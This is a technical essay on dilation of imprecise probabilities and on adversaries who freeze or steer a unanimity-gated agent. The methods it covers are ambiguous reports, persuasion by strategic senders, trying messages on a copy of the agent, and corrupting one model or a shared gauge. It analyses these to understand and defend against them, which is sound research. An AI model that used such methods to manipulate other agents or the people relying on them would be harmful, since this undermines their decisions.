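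Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of this effect, dilation, in 1993. Write $\underline{P}(A)$ and $\overline{P}(A)$ for the lowest and highest probability that any model gives to an event $A$. In the definition used by Pedersen and Wheeler (2015), in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, a set of possible reports dilates $A$ if, for every report $E$ in the set,

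$$\underline{P}(A \mid E) < \underline{P}(A) \le \overline{P}(A) < \overline{P}(A \mid E).$$

They illustrate it with a matching coin like the one above. Gong and Meng (2017) give a more natural case in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, join a trial in which chance decides who gets which of two treatments. Before the draw, by symmetry, Oreta has a probability of one half of improving more than Tang. Once the draw is known, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because nobody knows which treatment is better or how the patients differ.

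### Why free information usually helps

Dilation conflicts with a principle named after the statistician I. J. Good, which recommends hearing free and relevant information before making a final decision. For an agent with a single model, Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, recall that Good proved it in 1967. If $e$ ranges over the possible reports, then

$$\max_f E_p[u(f)] \;\le\; \sum_e p(e)\,\max_f E_p[u(f)\mid e].$$

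The agent could always ignore the report and do what it would have done anyway, so on average the report cannot leave it worse off.

This inequality holds for each of the reservoir agent's models. An agent with only the 0.3 model would take the coin bet after no match and refuse it after a match, which raises its expected gain from 0.5 to 1.15. An agent with only the 0.6 model would do the reverse, which raises its expected gain from 0.5 to 0.7. But when the agent has both models, the bet has a positive expected gain under one and a negative expected gain under the other, whichever report it hears, so the gate always blocks the bet. The agent therefore gains nothing, whereas under every model it would expect to gain 0.5 by accepting the bet without hearing the report.

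### Which reports dilate

Whether a report dilates an event depends on how the models connect the two. Under any one model,

$$p(A \mid E) - p(A) = \frac{p(A \cap E) - p(A)\,p(E)}{p(E)}.$$

The report raises the probability of $A$ if the numerator is positive and lowers it if the numerator is negative. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, stress that dilation does not occur when the numerator is zero under every model, meaning the agent knows that the event and the report are independent. The coin is independent of the flood, but it is independent of the match only under the model that gives the flood a probability of exactly 0.5.

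Dilation is certain if every possible report would lower the probability of $A$ in some model that started with the lowest probability and raise it in some model that started with the highest. The coin meets this condition easily because all the models start at 0.5, which is therefore both the lowest and the highest starting probability.

A report can cause dilation only if it lowers the probability of $A$ in every model that then gives $A$ its lowest probability, and raises it in every model that then gives $A$ its highest.

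A condition that is both necessary and sufficient proved harder to state. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, found one for reports with two possible outcomes. Their simplest case has two models, $P$ and $Q$, and all mixtures of them. Suppose $P$ gives $A$ the lower probability, the two models disagree about the direction, and the numerator above has the same size $\gamma$ under both. Then dilation occurs exactly when

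$$\gamma > \left[Q(A) - P(A)\right] \times \max\{P(\text{not } E),\, Q(\text{not } E)\}.$$

The models' disagreement about what the report means has to be large compared with their existing disagreement about $A$, so the events they agree on are the easiest to dilate.

Pedersen and Wheeler later published conditions meant to cover every case, but Nielsen and Stewart (2021) showed in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* that these were wrong. In their counterexample, the probability of $A$ ranges from 0.25 to 0.625 at first and from 0.27 to 0.83 after one of the reports. The models disagree about direction in the way the conditions required, but the bottom of the range rises, so there is no dilation. Dilation does occur in reverse, since learning whether $A$ happened widens the range for the event that had served as the report.

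Pedersen and Wheeler (2019), in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, repaired the result by comparing each model's probability after the report with the lowest and highest probabilities that any model gave before it, instead of with that model's own earlier probability. The repaired condition is correct but nearly restates the definition, so the sufficient condition is more useful for judging a particular report.

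### A gauge that may be wired backwards

The coin bet is artificial. To freeze the agent's decisions about the reservoir, an adversary needs a report that is relevant to the flood, but the agent must not know whether the report makes a flood more or less likely.

Suppose a river gauge reads "high" or "low". It is right 80% of the time if it is wired correctly and wrong 80% of the time if it is wired backwards. The models' probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9 for correct wiring and from 0.3 to 0.6 for a flood, and the model set contains every combination of the two. The table shows the effect of one reading.

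| Wiring | Reading | Flood probability | Margin of A | Margin of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | none | 0.30 to 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| known to be correct | high | 0.63 to 0.86 | 5.6 | -2.3 |
| known to be correct | low | 0.10 to 0.27 | -0.8 | 4.7 |
| unknown | high | 0.13 to 0.81 | -0.4 | -1.7 |
| unknown | low | 0.13 to 0.81 | -0.4 | -1.7 |

If the agent knows whether the gauge is wired correctly or backwards, the reading tells it which offer to take. If it doesn't know, it refuses both offers after either reading, although it would have accepted either one without the gauge. The sufficient condition is met here because the models with the lowest flood probability disagree about what the reading means. In some of them "high" is evidence against a flood, and in others "low" is. The models with the highest flood probability are split in the same way.

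The adversary only has to forward the reading before the agent accepts an offer. It doesn't have to lie, tamper with the gauge or know whether a flood is coming. If the agent has already taken A when it gets the reading, it keeps A, because the models then disagree about giving it up.

The doubt can also concern the person speaking. Gong and Meng discuss an old puzzle about three condemned prisoners, one of whom will receive parole. Prisoner A asks a guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names B. If A is the one paroled, the guard could have named either, so let $t$ be the probability that the guard then names B. A's chance of parole, which was one third, becomes

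$$\frac{t/3}{t/3 + 1/3} = \frac{t}{1+t}.$$

If A knows nothing about $t$, this ranges from 0 to one half, and the range is the same if the guard names C. A speaker who chooses such habits can do more, but dilation only requires that the listener doesn't know them.

These reports are difficult to screen out. Wasserman and Seidenfeld's results suggest that a filter based on relevance under the agent's best single model would let the worst ones through. They consider a model set built by mixing a small share of arbitrary distributions into one central distribution. The closer a report is to being irrelevant under the central distribution, the smaller the share needed for dilation. For example, the gauge is uninformative under a model that puts the chance of correct wiring at 0.5, so reading it would seem harmless.

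Wasserman and Seidenfeld also prove that if an agent has an imprecise probability for any event, independent coin tosses can dilate some event, provided one of the coins can have a suitable bias. They add that the agent may not care about the dilated event, and that nobody had measured how often agents do care. The first point is somewhat reassuring when evidence arrives by chance, but much less so when an adversary selects it.

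### Whether more data help

More data of the same kind don't resolve the problem with the gauge. Suppose it takes thousands of readings during one storm, with separate errors each time, and about 80% come out high. Then either a flood is coming and the wiring is correct, or no flood is coming and the wiring is backwards. For a model that gives the flood a probability of $p$ and correct wiring a probability of $w$, the flood probability approaches

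$$\frac{pw}{pw + (1-p)(1-w)},$$

which runs from about 0.05 to 0.93 across the model set. If about 80% come out low, the limits are the same. The range is wider than after one reading, and further readings won't narrow it.

Data about the wiring do help. Suppose the agent finds records of three past storms in which the gauge was right. Each record multiplies the odds of correct wiring by four, so the lowest probability of correct wiring under any model is now 0.88. If the flood probabilities haven't changed, a high reading moves them to between 0.53 and 0.86, and the agent accepts A. A low reading moves them to between 0.10 and 0.36, and the agent accepts B.

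This holds only if no model was certain from the start that the gauge was wired backwards. If one was, no record would change that, and its disagreement could still stop the agent from acting.

Stewart and Nielsen cite a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins which shows that, given a few assumptions, agents who start with different probabilities almost surely come to agree as shared evidence accumulates. Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld extended it to certain sets of probabilities. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman warned in 1997 that results about the limit are not always a useful guide to the short run, and studied dilation partly for that reason. Stewart and Nielsen reply that dilation is compatible with eventual agreement. The models in the matching-coin example can dilate now and still merge later if the agent learns in a suitable way. But an agent facing an imminent flood has to act in the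 short run, before it can rely on its models merging.

Ordinary statistical data cause dilation less often than these examples suggest. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that if some possible observation is more probable under every value inside a hypothesis than under any value outside it, the data cannot dilate that hypothesis. In one of their examples, a coin's unknown bias lies in one of $k$ equal intervals. The agent knows the probability of each interval but nothing about where in the interval the bias lies. One toss dilates only the one or two intervals nearest the middle, so the problem shrinks as the intervals become narrower.

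### Whether dilation is a fault

Stewart and Nielsen name Roger White and Brett Topey among the philosophers who take dilation as a reason to give up imprecise probabilities. It seems wrong that an agent should expect to become less certain whatever it learns, and worse that it should pay to avoid learning, and an agent with a single model never has either problem.

Others, including James Joyce, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, think dilation can be reasonable. Constantinos Goutis made a simple case for this in a comment printed with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper. On this view, dilation reveals uncertainty that was already there. The models agreed on the probability of heads, but they already disagreed about the probability of heads together with a match, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.30.

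Stewart and Nielsen measure disagreement by the largest gap between two models' probabilities for any event. They show that dilation need not increase this gap, which supports Goutis. In the coin example, the largest gap is 0.3 both before and after the report. Before the report, the models disagree by that much about the flood and agree about the coin, and afterwards they disagree by that much about both.

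Pedersen and Wheeler (2014) argue that the most sensational examples come from careless modelling. These examples describe the report and the event as independent, then use a set of models in which they are not. Pedersen and Wheeler also distinguish proper dilation, where the model set correctly represents what is known about how the events are related, from improper dilation, where it does not. If the reservoir's operator has the wiring diagram but nobody put it into the models, the freeze is improper and the operator can fix it. It is therefore worth checking the model set after a freeze. Checking doesn't help in the coin example, where the models already represent everything the agent knows, and an adversary can look for reports about which the agent really is ignorant.

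Following the philosopher Isaac Levi, Wasserman and Seidenfeld also distinguish ranges by where they come from. If an agent has a precise probability but hasn't finished working it out, more effort will narrow the range and dilation will fade. But the range may instead be a complete description of what the agent believes, with nothing left to work out. Wasserman and Seidenfeld disagreed about how serious dilation is. Their paper sets out the principle that an agent shouldn't accept a gamble if it knows that, whatever it learns, it will refuse even a slightly improved version. Dilation violates this principle. The reservoir agent, for example, would refuse the coin bet after either report even with 0.3 added to both payoffs. Wasserman found such violations unacceptable. According to Pedersen and Wheeler, Seidenfeld responded to similar cases under maxmin by rejecting the decision rule and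 keeping dilation.

Seidenfeld's diagnosis seems more accurate for the unanimity-gated agent. Each model updates correctly on the report. The loss arises because the gate requires agreement after the report, when the models no longer agree about the bet as they did before.

### Refusing to listen

The agent could decline to hear the report. Wasserman and Seidenfeld mention an early proposal of this kind by Weichselberger and Pöhlmann, who found dilation in an expert system and suggested not gathering the information that caused it. In the coin bet, declining is better according to every model, because deciding without the report is worth 0.5, while hearing it leads the agent to refuse the bet, which is worth nothing.

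The agent would therefore pay any amount under 0.5 to avoid hearing the report, or to lock in its choice first. Joseph Kadane and colleagues called such a payment "negative tuition". The witness could charge for withholding the report, and someone who holds the gauge reading could charge more, because hearing the reading would make the agent lose option A, which is worth at least 1.6 under every model.

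An agent that refuses to look at gauges of uncertain quality also loses whatever the evidence is worth once the agent can interpret it. If it knew the gauge was wired correctly, it could plan to take A after "high" and B after "low", which is worth about 6.4 even under the least favourable model. To refuse a harmful report, the agent also has to recognise it before reading it, and an adversary can put the gauge reading in the same message as a warning the agent needs.

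It is better to set the reading aside until someone has checked the wiring. If the agent has already seen the reading, checking the wiring afterwards leads to the same beliefs, because the order of the evidence doesn't matter when each model updates by Bayes' rule. But the offers may have expired by then.

### Planning before the report

The agent could also settle beforehand what it will do after each report. There are three ways to accept the coin bet at least some of the time:

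| Plan | Value at 0.3 | Value at 0.6 | Margin over refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after either report | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accept only after a match | -0.65 | 0.7 | -0.65 |
| Accept only after no match | 1.15 | -0.2 | -0.2 |

Only the first plan passes the default gate. If it then becomes the default, inertia keeps the agent on it, because the models disagree about whether to drop the bet, whichever report arrives. This is the result Bastianello and colleagues recounted earlier, that Bewley's agent stays consistent over time when it updates model by model. The agent gets its 0.5 and hears the report without having to pay anyone.

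An agent with inertia still responds to later evidence on which the models agree. Suppose it has committed to A, and then learns that the gauge is wired correctly and reads "low". Every model now ranks B above A, so the agent switches if B is still available.

The plan has drawbacks, however. After a match, the agent takes a bet with an expected loss of 1.3 under the 0.3 model, while another agent with the same beliefs and no plan refuses it. Elga objected that Sally's choice depended on a past offer that no longer made any difference, and the same objection applies here. In practice, the agent also has to foresee both the report and the bet. If the report is a surprise, the agent could try to work out what it would have planned, but for that it has to know what else the witness might have said and when the witness would have kept quiet.

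Planning fails under the best-option gate. The best plan is to accept only after no match under the 0.3 model, but only after a match under the 0.6 model. No plan is best under every model, so the agent stays with its default. Without the report, this agent would have accepted the bet. Telling it that a report is coming is enough to freeze it, because that gives it more plans to choose from.

### Updating by another rule

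So far, each model has updated separately by Bayes' rule. In *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, Grove and Halpern (1998) examine how strong the case for this is. For a single model, van Fraassen showed that conditioning is the only rule that meets two plausible requirements. The agent must become certain of what it has learned, and the result must not depend on how someone describes the possibilities. For sets of models, many rules meet both requirements. Grove and Halpern need seven requirements to single out conditioning, and they concede that their list is less compelling than van Fraassen's. A designer who wants to avoid dilation therefore has some freedom to change the rule.

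One alternative, the maximum-likelihood rule, keeps only the models under which the report was most probable and conditions those on the report. This doesn't help with the coin bet, because a match had probability 0.5 under every model. With the gauge, it makes things worse. A high reading is most probable under the model with a flood probability of 0.3 and a 0.1 chance of correct wiring, and a low reading under the one with the same flood probability and a 0.9 chance of correct wiring. After either reading, only one model remains and its flood probability falls to 0.13, so the agent accepts B.

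Every model initially gave the flood a probability of at least 0.3, so the agent can predict that it will soon hold a belief that all its models now reject. A trader can exploit this with a ticket that pays 10 if the flood comes. The agent will buy the ticket for 2.90 before the reading and sell it for 1.40 afterwards, losing 1.50 for certain. Gong and Meng call this pattern sure loss. The rule also makes the order of the evidence matter, as Grove and Halpern point out, which gives an adversary another way to exploit the agent.

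Another rule, which Grove and Halpern call constraining, keeps only the models that already assigned probability 1 to what the agent has now learned. No model assigned probability 1 to a match, so the rule would remove them all. Taken literally, the requirement that all models agree would then let the agent approve anything, because the requirement is always met when there are no models.

Gong and Meng compare model-by-model updating with two other rules. One, by the statistician Arthur Dempster, assigns weights to sets of possibilities. In the reservoir example, we can give a weight of 0.3 to "flood", 0.4 to "no flood" and 0.3 to "either", and split each equally between heads and tails. After a match, an "either" case with heads must be a flood, and an "either" case with tails must be no flood. Heads with a flood then has a total weight of 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, and tails with no flood has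 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. Dividing 0.30 by the total of 0.65 gives heads a probability of 0.46. After no match, the same steps give heads 0.54. The agent accepts the bet in both cases because it only needs the probability of heads to be above 0.44.

But either report also replaces the flood probability's range of 0.3 to 0.6 with a single number, 0.46, even though the coin toss has nothing to do with the river. The agent now ranks A above B because of this change. Under this rule, an adversary can use an irrelevant report to remove the models' disagreement and the vetoes it causes. The Geometric rule, the other alternative Gong and Meng consider, can widen a range that Dempster's rule narrows, or the reverse. Gong and Meng conclude that no automatic rule can replace judgment about the missing information.

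Other proposals have the agent disregard some evidence. Under Henry Kyburg's theory of evidential probability, the agent always uses the most precise estimate available, so its probability for heads stays at 0.5 and it accepts the bet. Pedersen and Wheeler report that this conflicts with Bayesian conditioning, and that new information can still make an estimate less precise in some cases. They also describe a 2004 proposal by Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern, in which the agent tests whether updating a given hypothesis on a given item of evidence would help in expectation. The test requires probabilities about the agent's own probabilities, and it is unclear how to interpret these.

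The most ambitious aim is a procedure that narrows the range whatever the outcome, which Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023) call constriction in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*. They prove that conditioning on an experiment with finitely many outcomes cannot achieve this, because at least one outcome must leave some model's probability at or beyond an end of the old range. Even the correctly wired gauge moves the range up or down instead of narrowing it within its old ends.

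Procedures that do constrict don't get their precision from the evidence. Caprio and Seidenfeld discuss deliberately forgetting the result of an experiment, picking one distribution from the set by a fixed criterion, and pooling, in which several people keep averaging their opinions until they agree. If the reservoir agent pooled its models into one with a flood probability of 0.45, it would accept the coin bet after either report, with a gain of 0.05 after a match and 0.95 after no match. If whoever set the weights had put the pooled probability above 0.5, the agent would rent the pumps.

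## What a strategic informant can gain

An adversary can freeze the reservoir agent with a gauge reading only if the agent cannot interpret the gauge. An informant who designs the report can deliberately make it impossible to interpret, which economists call ambiguous persuasion. The sender commits in advance to a rule for producing messages but leaves part of the rule open, so the receiver can't work out how reliable a message is, even if the sender never lies.

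The idea extends Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender commits to a fully specified rule, such as a test with known error rates. In 2014, in work on mechanism design, Bose and Renou took the first step by adding a round of ambiguous communication before the stage that decides who gets what. Beauchêne, Li and Li applied the idea to persuasion in 2019. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019) point out in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation* that in the motivating examples of both papers, a message is either truthful or misleading and nobody knows the odds.

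### A politician and a voter

*Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* (Cheng, 2021) illustrates the result of Beauchêne, Li and Li with a voter who chooses between the status quo and a new policy that is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose the status quo is worth 0 and the new policy is worth 2 if good and -1 if bad. With no further information, the new policy has an expected value of 0.5, so the voter would choose it. A politician wants the voter to keep the status quo whether the new policy is good or bad.

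With an ordinary test, whose error rates are known, the politician can succeed at most three quarters of the time. A test achieves this if it reports "bad" whenever the policy is bad and half the time when it is good. After a "bad" report, the probability that the policy is bad is 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. The new policy is then worth 0, and we assume that an indifferent voter keeps the status quo.

Now suppose the politician commits to a perfect test that reports its result as X or Y. A draw from an urn with an unknown mix of colours decides which letter means "bad", and neither side sees the draw. If the voter hears X, the policy is certainly bad on one reading and certainly good on the other. A voter who updates on each reading separately ends up with probabilities from 0 to 1 that the policy is good. If the voter uses maxmin, they keep the status quo because the new policy's worst case is -1,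 and they do the same after Y. The politician succeeds every time, and the voter gets 0 instead of the 0.5 they could have expected by ignoring the report.

In a second paper, Cheng (2021), in *A Concavification Approach to Ambiguous Persuasion*, shows how to calculate the most a sender can get from such a receiver. Let $p$ be a probability that an ordinary message could leave the receiver with. The sender may surround $p$ with any range $P$ that contains it, and picks the range that leads to the best action for the sender:

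$$v(p) = \max_{P \ni p} \; \text{sender's payoff at } p \text{ when the receiver acts on } P.$$

The sender then chooses a mixture of values of $p$ that averages to the receiver's initial probability, as in Bayesian persuasion, and maximises the average of $v(p)$. In the voter example, the range from 0 to 1 contains every $p$ and always leads to the status quo, so the politician can guarantee success. To produce a wide range, the sender replaces one message with several and doesn't reveal which is which, as with X and Y.

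This works for the politician because the status quo is the safe option. In *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version for games such as one where a seller offers several products. The buyer starts out unconvinced, hears the seller's message, and then buys a product only if confident enough that it is the right one. If one product is worth the same to the buyer whatever the facts, the seller gains from ambiguity when the buyer is sufficiently averse to it. If not buying is the safe option, the seller gains nothing from ambiguity.

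### When planning ahead removes the gain

The voter could decide before hearing the message. Always choosing the new policy is worth 0.5 whatever the letters mean, because the labelling doesn't affect the policy, while always keeping the status quo is worth 0. A voter who commits to the better plan always chooses the new policy, so the politician would do better with the ordinary test.

Cheng proves that this holds generally when both sides judge their options by the worst case. By the minimax theorem, the receiver's best plan against a set of possible rules is also a best response to some single rule in the set. If the sender had committed to that rule alone, the receiver would have chosen the same plan. The sender's worst case over the whole set can't be better than the result under that one rule, so the sender gains nothing by leaving the rule open.

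The last step fails if the sender doesn't judge by the worst case. Cheng and colleagues show that a less cautious sender can gain even from a receiver who plans, though never when the receiver has only two actions. In their main example, a regulator designs a stress test for banks, and an investor chooses among three investments, one of them speculative. The best ordinary test is equivalent to running a fully informative test 75% of the time and an uninformative one otherwise. Both sides prefer the informative test as long as the investor follows its recommendations, but if the regulator used it more often, bad news would be so credible that the investor would speculate.

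If the investor doesn't know the odds of each test and dislikes not knowing, they act as if the uninformative test were more likely than it is. The regulator can then run that test more often without setting off speculation. For one degree of ambiguity aversion, its share rises from 75% to 78% and the regulator's payoff from 1.25 to 1.28. The investor gains too. By their own initial assessment, a receiver who plans never does worse than with no communication. This makes the case much less worrying than the voter's.

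Cheng and colleagues also find that the sender gains nothing from a planning receiver if the sender already knows how the ambiguity will resolve and the receiver knows this. Such a sender would never accept less than the best ordinary report gives, because it could always use that report instead. But the receiver's response is also a best response to some average of the possible rules, so the sender's payoffs, averaged the same way, can't exceed that amount.

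### A receiver who stays with a default

Most of these receivers use maxmin or something close to it. A unanimity-gated agent in the voter's place would respond differently, depending on its default. If the default is the status quo, worth 0 under every model, the gate gives the same answer as maxmin and the agent freezes. If the new policy is the default, the agent drops it only if every model favours dropping it. After X, the models that read X as "good" expect to lose 2 by dropping the policy, so the agent keeps it. The table shows how often the politician gets the status quo:

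| Receiver | Ordinary test | Unknown labels |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, decides after the message | 3/4 | always |
| Maxmin, keeps to a plan | 3/4 | never |
| Gated, default is the status quo | 3/4 | always |
| Gated, default is the new policy | just under 3/4 | never |

Ambiguity pushes a maxmin receiver towards the safe option and a gated agent towards its default, even if the default is riskier.

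When there is only one offer, a sender who wants the agent to leave its default can't gain from ambiguity. If the agent accepts the offer after some message, every model must prefer the offer to the default under every possible reading of that message. The agent would therefore still accept if the sender announced one of those readings in advance, since that would leave fewer ways for a model to reject the offer. With several offers this argument can fail, because announcing the reading may make a rival offer acceptable to every model.

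A sender who wants the default to stand needs enough doubt to produce one veto after each message. Let $p$ be the probability that the new policy is bad, and let $w$ be the highest probability that any model gives to X meaning "bad". After X, the odds that the policy is bad, under the most pessimistic model, are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

The agent refuses the new policy once these odds reach 2. This requires a $w$ of only 2/3 if $p$ is 0.5, but about 0.995 if $p$ is 0.01. Strong initial evidence therefore protects the agent, unless one of its models is almost certain about the labels.

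Only an ambiguous report can freeze the reservoir agent. To block both option A (the early drawdown) and option B (the water sale), a report must leave one model with flood odds of 1/5 or less and another with odds of 2 or more, which is at least a tenfold spread. The models start with odds from 3/7 to 3/2, a 3.5-fold spread. A report of known reliability multiplies all the odds by the same number, so the spread doesn't change and at least one option still passes. The gauge with unknown wiring widened the spread to about 28-fold, which let it block both options.

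As with the coin bet, the gated agent can protect itself by approving the new policy before the message arrives, but only if it already knows about the offer and uses the default gate.

### Moving a sceptical receiver

A sender who wants the agent to act has to remove vetoes instead of adding them. Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026), in *Causal Persuasion*, study how to do this when the models are causal diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. A receiver sees that an action and a good outcome are correlated, but acting pays only if the action causes the outcome. Their sceptical receiver acts only if it does so in every diagram consistent with the data. Write $b(M)$ for the benefit of acting under diagram $M$, and let acting cost 1. The receiver acts if

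$$\min_M \{b(M) - 1\} > 0,$$

where the minimum covers all the consistent diagrams. Since not acting is worth 0 in every diagram, this is the default gate with inaction as the default.

The sender can't falsify data but can choose which variables to disclose. The receiver then sees exactly how those variables are related, and considers no others. If the sender discloses only the action and the outcome, the data fit causation in either direction, so the receiver does nothing. To get the receiver to act, the sender has to find further variables whose data rule out every rival causal diagram.

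Sometimes disclosing one extra variable is enough. Suppose a business school wants an employee to believe that an MBA raises earnings. It discloses job tenure, which affects earnings and is unrelated to having an MBA. But among people with the same earnings, tenure and having an MBA are correlated. If higher earnings led people to take MBAs, tenure would be correlated with having an MBA in the whole population too, which it isn't. In the only remaining diagram, the MBA and tenure both raise earnings, so the employee is persuaded. Two extra variables also suffice if they are independent of each other and affect the outcome only through the action.

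In this example, though, the MBA has no effect on earnings. Ability and social skills lead people both to take MBAs and to earn more, and the school didn't mention either. Every diagram the employee considers leads to the same false conclusion, although all the data are true. Unanimity fails because the true diagram is missing, as it failed when Akewar and Ranjan left the true state off their agent's list, but here an interested party chose what to leave out.

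This kind of deception fails if the outcome really causes the action. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that whichever variables the sender discloses, at least one consistent diagram keeps the true direction, which is enough to stop a sceptical receiver from concluding that the action causes the outcome. The school succeeds because neither variable causes the other.

Correcting the employee is harder than misleading them. An employer who discloses ability alone changes nothing, because MBAs and earnings are still correlated among people of equal ability. The employer has to disclose every common cause. Here those are ability and social skills, but in other cases there could be many more.

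Suppose someone instead discloses both tenure and the results of a scholarship lottery, which affects who takes an MBA but is unrelated to earnings. The tenure data imply that MBAs raise earnings and the lottery data imply that they lower them, so no diagram fits both. Burkovskaya and Starkov's receiver accepts a claim only if at least one diagram fits the data. A programmed gate needs the same condition, because a check that all models agree passes automatically when no models are left. With this condition, anyone can freeze the agent by publishing the lottery results alongside the tenure data.

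A receiver that allowed for undisclosed causes could infer, after seeing both tenure and the lottery, that MBAs and earnings share a hidden cause. But Burkovskaya and Starkov note that a hidden common cause can explain any data, so a receiver that let every such explanation stop it from acting would never act. The designer has to decide which hidden causes the receiver should take seriously, and that decision determines how easily someone can steer or freeze it.

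### Laboratory tests

The theory of ambiguous persuasion assumes that ambiguous messages make people more cautious. Shishkin and Ortoleva (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 2023) tested this with 91 Princeton undergraduates. Each student valued a bet that paid $20 if they correctly guessed the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. They then valued a similar bet after receiving a message stating the colour. A chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition determined whether the message was true or false. If people update on each possibility separately, those who dislike ambiguity should value the bet less after either message, and should pay to avoid the message.

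Only 31% of the 35 students classed as ambiguity-averse gave a lower value than before, while 57% gave exactly the same value and 11% a higher one. When Shishkin and Ortoleva asked what the message was worth to them, about half gave a value of zero and 37% a negative one. The 17 students who liked ambiguity raised their valuations by a median of $1, so it is unlikely that everyone overlooked the messages.

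Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest two explanations. People may plan ahead and stick to the plan, or they may ignore messages that can only hurt them. Both explanations fit the experiment's result. Cheng takes the result as support for planning, but Shishkin and Ortoleva cite two other experiments in which people were more likely to make a new judgment after receiving new information than to keep to an earlier plan.

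Kops and Pasichnichenko got a different result in 2020. According to *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022), people in the 2020 experiment chose between two similar options and would see an ambiguous message with either. The message mattered only for the second option, which paid slightly more in every case. People preferred the first, and they avoided the message altogether when they could. The information had negative value for them, since they gave up money to keep the message from mattering. The results may differ because people notice the message's drawback more easily when they choose directly than when they are asked about its price.

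Kellner and colleagues ran their own experiment with 119 participants in Mannheim and Düsseldorf. Participants guessed a number between 0 and 100 and earned more the closer they came. One message meant that the number was below 50. Two others split the upper half at a known cutoff, but the colour drawn from an urn decided which one meant the lower part. If the urn's composition is unknown, a participant who considers the colours equally likely should guess 75 after either message. A maxmin participant should shift towards the cutoff, guessing about 66 when the cutoff is 54 and about 84 when it is 96.

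The main analysis covers the 48% of participants who had shown they could update correctly on simpler messages. Among the ambiguity-averse members of this group, moving the cutoff from 54 to 96 raised guesses by about 5 points when the urn's composition was unknown, after allowing for a general tendency to guess near the cutoff. Maxmin predicts a rise of about 18 points. Ambiguity-neutral participants showed no significant effect. The evidence that ambiguity caused the shift is fairly weak, because the estimate for ambiguity-averse participants who knew the urn's composition was about 4 points, which is not significantly different from zero but not clearly different from 5 either.

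Kellner and colleagues suggest that people ignore an ambiguous message only when it has no value overall. The messages in their study always revealed whether the number was above 50, so anyone who ignored them would have lost useful information. If they are right, a sender who wants to influence people should combine the ambiguity with information they need.

### Why a programmed agent may be more exposed

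None of these experiments tested a unanimity-gated agent, but there are reasons to expect it to do worse than the students. The students may have protected themselves by ignoring harmful messages, and a program that updates every model on every input lacks that protection unless a designer adds it. The participants in Germany moved only part of the way towards the maxmin answer, whereas a gate can only accept or refuse. If a message pushes one model's margin slightly below zero, the agent refuses the offer, just as it would if every model opposed it.

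A sender with a copy of the agent could also test thousands of messages on it and send the one that freezes it. If the agent is deterministic, it would respond as the copy did. People's responses are less predictable, and people can become suspicious of an informant who benefits from their confusion. The agent's models include the informant's motives only if someone has built them in.

On the other hand, a designer can make a program commit to a plan, while people may find it hard to commit themselves. An agent that had approved the new policy before hearing X or Y would be safe from the politician. The politician's best response would be to send the message before the agent learns that the new policy is available.

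## Corrupting one model or its inputs

An attacker who controls one of the agent's models can freeze the agent without sending an ambiguous message. Suppose the reservoir agent has seven models, with flood probabilities of 0.30, 0.35 and so on up to 0.60. Option A (the early drawdown) beats the default when the probability is above 1/6, so it beats the default under all seven models. If the attacker changes one model's probability to 0.1, A is worth -0.8 under that model and the agent refuses it.

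Getting the agent to accept an offer it would refuse is much harder. Option C (the rental pumps) beats the default only when the flood probability is above 1/2. Two of the seven models already give a probability above that, so the attacker has to corrupt the other five. If the attacker has a 5% chance of corrupting each model, independently of the others, the chance of corrupting at least one of the seven is 30%, while the chance of corrupting all five is about one in three million. Adding models makes the agent easier to freeze, since the chance of corrupting at least one rises to 51% with fourteen models, but it also makes the agent harder to force into accepting an offer.

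This asymmetry disappears if the models share an input. Suppose all seven use the same river gauge. If a false reading is 2.4 times as likely with a flood as without one under every model, it raises even the lowest flood probability above 1/2, and the agent accepts C. If the false reading is instead 2.2 times as likely without a flood, it pushes the lowest probability below 1/6, which blocks A. The two attacks need false evidence of about the same strength. Giving each model its own gauge makes C much harder to force, but an attacker can still block A by tampering with a single gauge if that pushes its model's probability below 1/6.

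A veto can also steer the agent. Under the default gate, an agent that picks the largest margin would take A, but if a corrupted model blocks A, the agent takes option B (the water sale) instead. The same model can't also block B, because B fails only when the flood probability is above 2/3. A coin toss between A and B is worth 3 with or without a flood, so no flood probability can block it. These limits hold only if the models report probabilities and separate, trusted code calculates the values. A corrupted model that reports the values itself can rate every offer below the default.

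### Safety and liveness

Distributed systems researchers treat these two kinds of failure separately. A system has safety if it never does certain bad things, and liveness if it can always eventually do something useful. An agent that never leaves its default has perfect safety and no liveness. This definition of safety covers only what the agent does, so a frozen reservoir agent meets it even if the flood destroys the valley. Because a unanimity rule lets any model block an action, one honest model is enough to preserve safety, but a hostile model can use the same veto to destroy liveness.

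*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports an experiment in which hostile participants mostly damaged liveness. Groups of language-model agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on a number that one of them had proposed at the start, and the game ended early if two thirds voted to stop. Without hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger of the two models tested succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its instructions did not mention hostile agents, and in 59.1% when the instructions warned that some might be present, although none were.

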